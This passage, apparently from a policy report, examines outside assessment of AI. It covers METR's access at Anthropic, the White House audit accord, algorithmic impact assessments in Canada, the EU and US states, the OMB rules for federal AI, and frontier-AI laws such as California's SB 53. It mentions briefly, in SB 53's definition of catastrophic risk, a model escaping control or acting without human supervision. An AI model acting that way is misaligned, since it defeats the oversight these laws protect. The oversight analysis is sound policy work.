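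Anthropic likened the METR staff to the examiners whom American regulators station in large banks. Both have daily access on site, so they can notice what a company left out of its report. But METR lacks a bank examiner's authority. An examiner works for the government and has a legal right to see the books, and the bank cannot end the examination. Anthropic could end METR's stay, and METR could not compel it to hand over a document. METR can still complain in public, which would embarrass a company that advertises its openness.

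### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, made a looser promise on September 29, 2026, after meeting President Trump. They signed an accord that calls for internal controls, outside audits and review by an independent committee of each company's board. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also said it was very hard for outsiders to come in and get into such complex models, but two weeks later Anthropic announced that METR's staff were doing so.

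The accord relies heavily on companies to monitor themselves, and OpenAI's recent history gives reason to doubt that this will work. Duball cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about security months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. The outside auditor is the more important part of the accord because an internal team is of little use if executives can ignore it.

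On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31.

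The auditors may therefore start a month before the standards exist, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay for the audit. The published commitments do not require anyone to release the findings, so a company could currently meet every deadline without the public learning anything about its models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", which is fair if Congress or the task force later adds requirements on these points.

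### Why access and independence rarely go together

| Body | Who chooses the assessors | What they can see | What they can compel | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | Congress and two cabinet secretaries | Government briefings | Nothing from companies | 2018–2021 |
| House AI task force | Party leaders | Testimony | Nothing | February to December 2024 |
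| California working group | Governor | Published research and comments | Nothing | Under a year |
| Senate select committee (proposed) | Party leaders | Whatever it can obtain | Documents and testimony, if the Senate agrees | Up to the Senate |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Models that developers share | Nothing | No fixed end |
| CAISSI | Commerce Department, with growing White House influence | Models that developers share | Nothing | No fixed end |
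| *International AI Safety Report* | Its chair, with advisers named by governments | Published evidence | Nothing | While governments support it |
| METR at Anthropic | METR and Anthropic | Nearly what employees see | Nothing | While both agree |
| Four groups at OpenAI | The groups and OpenAI | An agreed scope | Nothing | While both agree |
| Accord auditors | Each company | Up to the company | Nothing | No fixed end |

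Of these bodies, only the proposed Senate committee could make a developer open its systems. The others that have good access depend on a company's agreement, which the company can refuse next time. An evaluator who wants to see the next model therefore has a reason to word a bad result gently, even if nobody asks for that. The California academics and Bengio's panel had no such access, so they lacked this incentive, but they also could not check companies' public claims.

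The British institute is a partial exception. It answers to neither the developers nor the American president, and it published an embarrassing result about a leading company's model. But American companies have no obligation to cooperate with a foreign institute, and they may cooperate less if its findings start to delay their products.

Bank supervision is a possible model for a law that combines access with independence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges them fees but hires the examiners itself, so banks don't choose who examines them. Khan estimated that a federal testing centre would cost $100 million a year, or about $17 million for each of the accord's six companies if they split it equally. A levy would protect the centre from budget fights in Congress, but not from White House pressure. Congress could guard against that pressure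 by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish a summary of every test by a set date. The publication rule could not be copied from bank supervision, because bank examiners' reports are confidential.

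## Algorithmic impact assessment laws from Canada to Colorado

Outside assessment of frontier models still depends mostly on developers agreeing to it. Several governments have made an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) compulsory for narrower systems, such as those that help decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a job. Canada has the longest record. The European Union has postponed its requirement, California's is new, and Colorado repealed its own before any business had to comply.

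### How Canada scores a system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is an internal government rule, not an Act of Parliament, and it binds federal departments but not private companies. It covers any system that makes, or helps an official make, a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if the system uses no AI. Before using such a system, a department completes a questionnaire whose score determines the system's impact level, from I to IV. Higher levels carry more duties.

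Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how this works for employment insurance. When new information arrives about a claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. This happens about 300,000 times a year, and more than 1.7 million cases came in during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that it could close the unchanged cases and send officers to the others. Its answers added up as follows:

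| Subject of the questions | The department's answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of not using the system | Slow or inefficient service | 2 |
| Kind of decision | Social assistance | 1 |
| Role of the system | Supports an officer | 2 |
| Duration and reversibility | Brief and reversible | 2 |
| Effects on rights, equality, health, finances and the environment | "Little to no impact" on each | 5 |
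| Personal information | Used in decisions about the same people; low security classification | 7 |
| Data sources and connections | Several sources, and links to other computer systems | 8 |
| Who collected and controls the data | The federal government | 3 |
| **Total** | | **30** |

The two routine questions about data sources and connections added more points than the five about harm to people and the environment. The version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* that fits this assessment had a maximum of 126 points, so the model scored about 24 percent, which falls within Level I because that level ends at 25 percent.

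The department had also answered "no" when asked whether the stakes of the decisions were very high. A "yes" would have added four points and moved the model to Level II. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) answered "yes" for a tool that identifies routine work permit applications and confirms that the applicants are eligible. That tool scored 52 points and reached Level II, according to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023). Both kinds of decision affect people's income, and reasonable officials could disagree about which has higher stakes.

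A department also earns points for its precautions. If it earns at least 80 percent of the available points, the tool deducts 15 percent from the risk score. The insurance model received 29 of 46 points, too few for the deduction. A system at Public Services and Procurement Canada received 37, just enough to lower its risk score from 54 to 46, though it would have been at Level II either way.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
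|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, after a refusal | Individual, after a refusal | Individual, after a refusal |
| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | By a human | By a human |
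| Approval before use | None | None | The department's top official | Treasury Board |

Only Level IV systems need approval from outside the department. The insurance model was rated Level I, so the department did not have to notify claimants of its use. One of the department's safeguards was that an officer would recalculate a benefit if the claimant asked about the file, but claimants who didn't know that a model had closed their case had little reason to ask.

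The department reported that the model correctly identified claims with no change 90 percent of the time. It acknowledged that the worst mistake would be to miss someone who was owed more money, but did not estimate how many people that would affect. It also pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog into six answers, including its explanation of why the effect on people's rights would be small.

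### How many assessments Canada has published

Departments were slow to start. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early Globe and Mail report that the Treasury Board itself had submitted the only assessment. In 2024, The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18. The immigration department (IRCC) had published seven by December 2023, according to the answer to a written parliamentary question in its *CIMM* (2023).

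It is harder to find out how many assessments there should have been. In 2025 a Treasury Board official said that the government had no "full and complete list" of its AI, according to a Canadian Press story carried by Global News (2025). That November the government published a register of more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, including some that departments were only exploring (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that 39 percent of the systems, or about 160, were in production.

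Comparing the 18 assessments with the 160 working systems unfairly suggests a poor record, because the two counts are more than a year apart and many of the registered systems translate text or summarise documents without helping to decide anything about a particular person. Das and colleagues found that 86 percent were for internal use, but internal use alone does not exempt a system, since the insurance model is also used internally. The register fields they list include the developer, users and data sources, but not whether the department completed an assessment. If the register linked to each assessment, or gave the reason none was needed, outsiders could calculate the compliance rate.

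Official reviewers have also found problems with quality. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper that does not represent the government's official view, identified weak explanations, unpublished expert reviews and confusion about when to release an assessment. The directive now requires departments to publish the expert review, or a summary of it, before using the system. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that assessments improve when lawyers and subject specialists work on them with computer scientists. IT departments often wrote the early ones alone.

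### Testing the questionnaires on students

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) tested whether completing an impact assessment template changes how people think. The researchers divided 38 students in a university course on AI and society into teams, with each student playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Each team had most of an 80-minute class to complete one of three templates: Canada's, Microsoft's or one from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. Half the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot that could be used for anything, and the others assessed the same chatbot as a tool for interviewing job applicants.

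Afterwards, half the students changed which value, such as fairness or safety, they considered most urgent for their product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. The templates also influenced which harms students noticed. Five who used Microsoft's form newly listed stereotyping among their main concerns, and several who used the American form mentioned children, because those forms included questions about them. Students could therefore overlook a harm that their form left out.

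Several students did not understand how Canada's tool calculated its scores. One wanted to see which other answers would have produced a lower score. Showing those answers could help a team design a safer system, but it could also help a department find the answers that keep its system at Level I.

Students assessing the general-purpose chatbot found that parts of all three forms did not fit, and those using Canada's complained most. Canada's form is written for assessors who know which decision the system will support. The study had no comparison group that discussed the product without a form, so some of the change may have come from the discussion itself. The students were also not under pressure to launch a product or please a manager.

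### The European Union's postponed assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a "high-risk" system. The duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* sets out. It also covers anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI does not have to complete an assessment, even though the Act treats hiring systems as high-risk.

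The organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who could be affected, and what harm they might suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It then sends the results to the national regulator using a template from the EU's AI Office. If a data protection assessment already covers some of this, the new document adds to it, according to the European Commission's *Article 27*.

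The Article 27 duty was due to begin on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved it to December 2, 2027, because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their regulators. The delay in setting up regulators is a good reason to postpone the duty, since organisations need somewhere to send their results. The missing standards are a weaker reason, because they mainly cover how developers should build a compliant system, and a welfare office can work out whom its software might hurt without them.

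The delay could last much longer for older systems. If a system is on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules generally apply only after a significant change to its design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply, but a bank could keep using an unchanged credit model indefinitely without assessing it.

### Colorado's assessment duty, repealed before it began

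Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It applied to systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers of these systems and businesses using them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses using the systems also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and after any substantial change, and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general. Most of the smallest businesses were exempt from the assessments.

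Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but complained that it created a "complex compliance regime", and soon formed a group to revise it. Businesses objected that the law was too complicated and expensive to follow, and Ball's essay about the dentist made a similar case. Two attempts to rewrite the law failed in 2025, but legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. xAI's lawsuit in April 2026 added to the pressure, and Polis signed the law's replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, about six weeks before the original was due to take effect. *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (CBS News, 2026) quotes Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, calling the first "pretty aggressive".

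Davis Wright Tremaine describe the new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence an important decision about someone. The business must provide:

- **Notice** before using the tool.
- **An explanation** within 30 days if the decision goes against the person, including the part the tool played.
- **Correction** of wrong personal data, if the person asks.
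- **Human review**, where commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can overrule the tool and does not simply defer to it.

The 2024 law included similar rights, so the main change is that the new law drops the duties to look for and prevent discrimination. It also excludes low-risk tools and explicitly lists spell-checkers, the example Reisman and colleagues had used to warn against careless definitions.

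In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center objects that the legislature removed the duty of care and the requirements for risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. It also objects that many of the industries most likely to use these tools are exempt from the remaining duties.

Suppose a hiring tool rejects applicants over 50 twice as often as equally qualified younger ones. Under the new law, a rejected applicant of 55 can learn that the employer used a tool, correct an error in the file and ask a person to review the decision. But an explanation given to one applicant will not reveal the pattern, which appears only when someone compares hundreds of applications. The repealed assessment requirement would have made the employer consider that risk every year. The new rights may still help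 someone rejected because of a simple data error, which an annual assessment could easily miss.

### California's privacy rules

Under California's privacy law, rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency that took effect on January 1, 2026 require a covered business to write a risk assessment before it sells personal data, processes sensitive data, or uses automated technology to make a significant decision about someone's job, housing, credit, education or health care. The business must weigh the benefits against the risks to privacy and update the assessment at least every three years. For activities that began before 2026, it has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

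Businesses must send the agency a summary by April 1, 2028, and the full assessment if officials ask for it. They don't have to publish the full assessment, so the public will learn less about these assessments than about Canada's. Even the agency will have little basis for judging their quality before 2028.

Separate duties for automated decisions begin on January 1, 2027, when businesses must tell people about the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and in many cases let them opt out. Before adopting these rules, the agency narrowed them to cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. An employer can avoid them by having someone with real authority consider the tool's recommendation, whereas Canada's directive also covers tools that only assist an official.

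California's civil rights regulator has also had rules on automated hiring since October 2025. They do not require an impact assessment, but they give employers a reason to test their systems for bias, because a court hearing a discrimination claim can consider whether the employer did so.

### Cost, quality and political survival

The complaints about cost in Colorado were predictions, because the legislature repealed the duty before any business had to write an assessment. California's privacy agency forecast that an early draft of its rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year, including the cost of cybersecurity audits. Canada could provide actual figures if departments recorded the hours they spend on each questionnaire.

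In Canada, departments score their own systems, and those scored at Level I are exempt from expert review. The systems that departments rate as harmless therefore get the least checking. A regulator could correct this at little expense by rescoring a random sample of Level I systems.

Canada's directive has probably survived because the government imposed it on itself. A Canadian bill to regulate private companies' AI lapsed with all other pending bills in January 2025, when Parliament was suspended at the prime minister's request. Colorado gave businesses nearly two years to lobby against its law before the law benefited anyone. California's rules affect businesses too, but they rest on a privacy law that voters approved in 2020, which the legislature may amend only in ways that further the law's purpose. With so few cases, other explanations are possible. For example, Colorado's governor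 had doubts about the state's law from the start.

None of these assessments shows whether a developer could judge the dangers of a frontier model. They cover how a known system will affect the people it makes decisions about, and the people who write them mostly use software that someone else built. A benefits office that fills out its form carelessly is weak evidence of how a company with its own testing laboratory would perform. We also cannot learn whether an assessment would prevent a biological attack from a benefits system that has caused no disaster.

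The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions and a new maximum of 169 points, but it still tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. Copying this instruction would be dangerous because a developer that had never tested whether its model could help make a virus would get a lower risk score than one that had tested and found that it could.

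## Impact assessments for AI used by US federal agencies

The US government, like Canada's, has an internal rule requiring agencies to assess some of their own AI before using it. The rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management. The rule is the nearest American parallel to NEPA, because the agency that wants to act must first study the likely effects.

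### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

OMB issued the first version of its rules in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum set minimum practices for AI that affected the public's rights or safety. From December 2024, agencies had to stop using any such AI that they could not bring into compliance, as Just Security explains.

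The inventory published that December listed 227 uses that affected rights or safety, and MeriTalk reports that 206 of them received extensions of up to a year. The federal chief information officer, Martorana (2025), wrote in *AI in Action* that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of these uses. Both figures can be right, because at most about 45 uses lacked an assessment and the other extensions may have been for different requirements, such as an independent evaluation.

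OMB kept most of the system after President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. In April 2025, its new director replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memo merged the two old categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to comply. It does not cover national security systems, and its minimum practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies.

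### Deciding whether a use is high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memo lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition in law enforcement, fraud detection in government services, and hiring for federal jobs. An official can overturn the presumption by sending a written explanation to the agency's chief AI officer.

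Whether an AI use counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". M-24-10 also used them in its definition, but its list of presumed uses covered any AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) contrasts that wording with the new test. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the evidence and then adopts the AI's conclusion, the official's own review is the basis for the decision, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

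That is sound for an official who reviews the evidence. But someone with 300 applications and an AI summary of each will probably read the top 20 closely, and the tool will have decided the outcome for the rest. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, suggests asking only whether the AI is part of the decision process, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Canada's directive comes close to that test.

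The Small Business Administration (SBA) was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans, which its inventory did not mention. Managers told the agency's inspector general that the use was not high-impact, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general disagreed and found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses.

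### From testing to a signature

An agency that accepts the high-impact label for a system must follow seven minimum practices. It begins by testing the system under realistic conditions. If the agency cannot examine the model or the training data, it can ask the service questions and record the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. With the second method, the agency relies on the vendor to run the test properly.

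The agency then completes a written impact assessment, which must contain:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with how the agency does the job now
- the quality of the data, and whether the data and model suit the purpose
- the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and planned ways to reduce harm
- a schedule for reassessment, and what happens after a significant change to the system
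- costs and expected savings
- the comments of an independent reviewer
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

The assessment must also consider the effects of not using AI, so it includes the comparison that Selbst wanted from police departments.

The independent reviewer works for the same agency but cannot have helped develop the system. The official who signs must see the reviewer's comments but does not need the reviewer's agreement. OMB encourages agencies to give the decision to whoever is accountable for the project's results. That person will be blamed if the system fails, but is also likely to be the one who most wants to launch it.

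The other five practices are monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Karkkainen found that NEPA lacked monitoring.

A chief AI officer can waive any of the seven requirements for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The officer must put the reasons in writing, tell OMB within 30 days and recertify the waiver every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. The agency must stop any other high-impact use that does not comply, and any high-impact use whose risks it cannot properly reduce. On paper this is stricter than NEPA, which lets an agency go ahead once it has described the harm.

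### What an inventory entry contains

Agencies do not have to publish the assessment itself. They publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, plus a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies must answer the questions about risk only for fully deployed high-impact uses, and most of those questions are multiple choice. One is whether the agency has completed an AI impact assessment. The form has a field for a link to the system's privacy assessment but not for a link to the AI impact assessment.

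Agencies may withhold information that the Freedom of Information Act exempts from disclosure, but not to hide errors or avoid embarrassment. They can report routine uses, such as drafting documents or writing code, as a simple list. The Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory.

Mobile Fortify, a phone app used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), has one of the more detailed entries in the *AI Use Case Inventory* that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published in January 2026. An officer photographs someone's face or identity document, or takes contactless fingerprints. The app sends the images to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which return possible matches with biographical details. The entry lists NEC as the vendor and May 20, 2025, as the launch date, and it states that ICE did not train, test or evaluate the models.

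The entry lists every safeguard as in progress, from testing before deployment to the appeal process. ICE should have described the potential impacts, but it wrote instead that the impact assessment would identify them. By then the app had been in use for about eight months. OMB's deadline had not yet passed, but an assessment finished after the launch could not inform the decision to launch.

The entry omits the error rate, the number of people scanned, whether they can refuse, and what an officer should do about a doubtful match. It lists "None" for demographic variables used by the model, which could mislead readers because a face-matching model can be less accurate for some groups even if it doesn't take race or sex as an input. DHS generally filled in its missing risk fields in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*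 (2026).

### Compliance after the April 2026 deadline

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses at 41 agencies, of which 445 (12.3 percent) are high-impact. In the 2024 inventory, agencies flagged 351 uses (16.5 percent). The counts below come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's data.

| Agency | Uses listed | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
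| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

NASA says most of its uses are still in research. The figure for Health and Human Services is harder to explain. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* found that none of the four uses the department had flagged in 2024 kept the label. One of them extracts details about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. The department says the tool only pulls facts out of notices, but a wrong fact about a parent could delay a reunion, no matter who makes the final decision.

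AI Analytics counted 37 high-impact uses with a completed impact assessment, 91 with one in progress and 317 with no answer. Only 16 had an established appeal process. Many of the uses with no answer are not yet deployed and do not need one, so the low total makes compliance look worse than it is. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85 percent lacked some of the required information.

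Some agencies have since caught up. Veterans Affairs filled in the risk fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. If all 90 entries record finished assessments that AI Analytics' count missed, the total would be about 127. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. But Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update when FedScoop checked in April. MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025* reports that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed assessment earlier in the year, although FedScoop found that all nine were already deployed.

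Agencies hardly ever asked for waivers. FedScoop found one, which let Los Alamos National Laboratory skip the independent review of a document search tool that the Energy Department does not class as high-impact. Waivers are probably rare because relabelling a system as not high-impact is easier. A waiver removes one required practice and must be renewed every year, while relabelling removes all seven. Around the deadline, the Energy Department relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records system. These changes may well have been corrections, since AI office assistants are seldom used to decide anyone's rights.

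Some of the changes at DHS are more troubling. CBP downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the risk answers it had published. ICE moved its licence plate reader from "deployed" back to "pilot", a status that can exempt it from the minimum practices, although the reader had been operating since September 2025. ICE also retired a model, in use since 2019, that scored immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The review may have prompted that decision, but DHS has not explained it.

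All these figures come from agencies' own reports. In 2024 the GAO recommended that DHS start verifying its inventory entries, and in early 2026 the GAO still listed the recommendation as open. The SBA did not publish its first inventory until March 2026. Its officials told the GAO that, because of poor records and staff turnover, they could not determine why the agency had not published earlier ones.

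### What agencies can ask a model's developer

Agencies buy much of their AI. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of deployed uses whose origin is known. Agencies therefore need information that only vendors have, and the contract is their main way to get it. M-25-21 encourages agencies to record a product's known limits and the source of its training data, and to check that the vendor has not trained the model on the agency's test questions. These are recommendations, so a vendor with a popular product can resist them.

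Agencies also negotiate AI contracts on their own. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies. According to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, it found that agencies were not collecting lessons from their purchases, which limited their ability to reuse good contract terms and tests. One office may win the right to see a developer's test results while another, buying the same model a month later, does not think to ask for it.

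Even full answers from the developer would not complete the agency's assessment, because the risk also depends on how the agency uses the model. A chatbot may be harmless when it drafts a meeting notice and high-impact when it summarises an asylum claim. The agency can test it on real case files and knows whom a mistake would harm. But it has no reason to test whether the model could help someone make a virus, because it would not use the model for that. The developer can test for that danger but cannot tell how a caseworker will treat an incomplete summary.

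The two kinds of assessment overlap when the model changes. An agency must plan to reassess after a significant modification, but it can do so only if it knows the vendor has made one. An OMB official said in April that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. One update could therefore affect many uses at once. If the developer published a report on what had changed, each agency would not have to find out for itself.

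### Where the parallel with NEPA fails

OMB published a draft of M-24-10 and received 208 comments in about a month, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The public cannot comment on an individual assessment in this way because it never sees a draft. Agencies must accept feedback "where appropriate", but M-25-21 only recommends methods such as hearings and surveys.

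The memo also creates no rights for the public. Someone whom Mobile Fortify misidentified might sue over the arrest under other laws, but could not rely on the memo to challenge a missing assessment. Under NEPA, an agency also judges its own project, but opponents can read its reasons and challenge them in court. The outside checks on AI assessments are OMB, which is also pressing agencies to adopt AI faster, and auditors such as the GAO and inspectors general, who can only recommend changes. The SBA accepted all six of its inspector general's recommendations, including one to identify high-impact uses better, but the inspector general will not close them until the agency shows it has carried them out.

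Without lawsuits, agencies have no reason to pad their documents as they do under NEPA, and they write too little instead. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained that Health and Human Services justified its exemptions in two sentences. OMB could require agencies to publish each assessment with sensitive details removed, as Canada does, and could reject any unexplained downgrade. Neither change would need a new law or give anyone a right to sue.

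## How far current frontier AI laws already require assessment

Federal agencies assess the AI systems they use, and a newer group of laws requires frontier developers to assess the models they build. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 begin to apply in 2027. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later.

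All of these laws require large developers to document how they assess the most serious risks of their models, but none requires them to compare releasing a model with other options or gives the public a chance to comment before release.

### What the three states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires four kinds of document from a large developer:

| Document | When it is due | Who receives it |
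|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | At all times, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Transparency report | By the day outside customers get the model | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office, in confidence |

The safety framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It also covers how the company decides whether to release a model or use it widely internally. The transparency report summarises the risk assessments for one model, their results and outsiders' role in them. A system card counts as a transparency report if it includes this information. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts,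 such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports.

These assessments cover only "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have caused the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. The definition would exclude a chatbot that worsened the delusions of 10,000 people one at a time.

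New York's law closely follows California's, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It also requires a framework that describes the company's practices "in detail", and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use the same template. Illinois also sets a 72-hour limit for incident reports, and it requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can check a company's claims more easily.

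### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois's main addition is a compulsory yearly audit from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which rely on documents that developers write themselves.

Under the law passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get only the redacted version, so they may be unable to tell what the developer removed.

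The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor does not have to test the model or judge whether the framework's thresholds are sensible. A developer that set a lax threshold and kept to it could therefore pass.

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" that would assess the risks of AI systems (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The verification organizations will report each year on their methods and funding, but the law doesn't require them to publish their findings about any model.

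The bill does not require developers to hire an auditor. Its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A company might still want an audit because a court can consider it in an injury case, though the audit would not decide the case. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors.

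SB 813 therefore requires no new assessment, but it may help produce competent auditors. California's criteria are due the day Illinois's audit requirement begins, so developers could use them to choose an auditor for Illinois.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta refused to sign in 2025.

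A signatory gives its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It also submits a Model Report by the day a model goes on the European market. If the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 working days later. Signatories may redact only what national security law requires.

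The Model Report must contain much more than a state transparency report does. The developer must estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is, explain why the risk is acceptable, and state what would make that explanation fail. The report must also include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Officials can then see some of the evidence themselves, although the developer still designs most of the tests.

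The Code also requires a company to estimate in its framework when it will have a model that reaches a higher tier of danger than any of its existing ones. These estimates can be checked later. Estimates of risk can be much vaguer, since the Code accepts a label such as "moderate". Such a label could be as hard to check as an impact statement's prediction that schools in St. Paul would have "sufficient capacity".

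The public sees far less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

### What follows a bad finding

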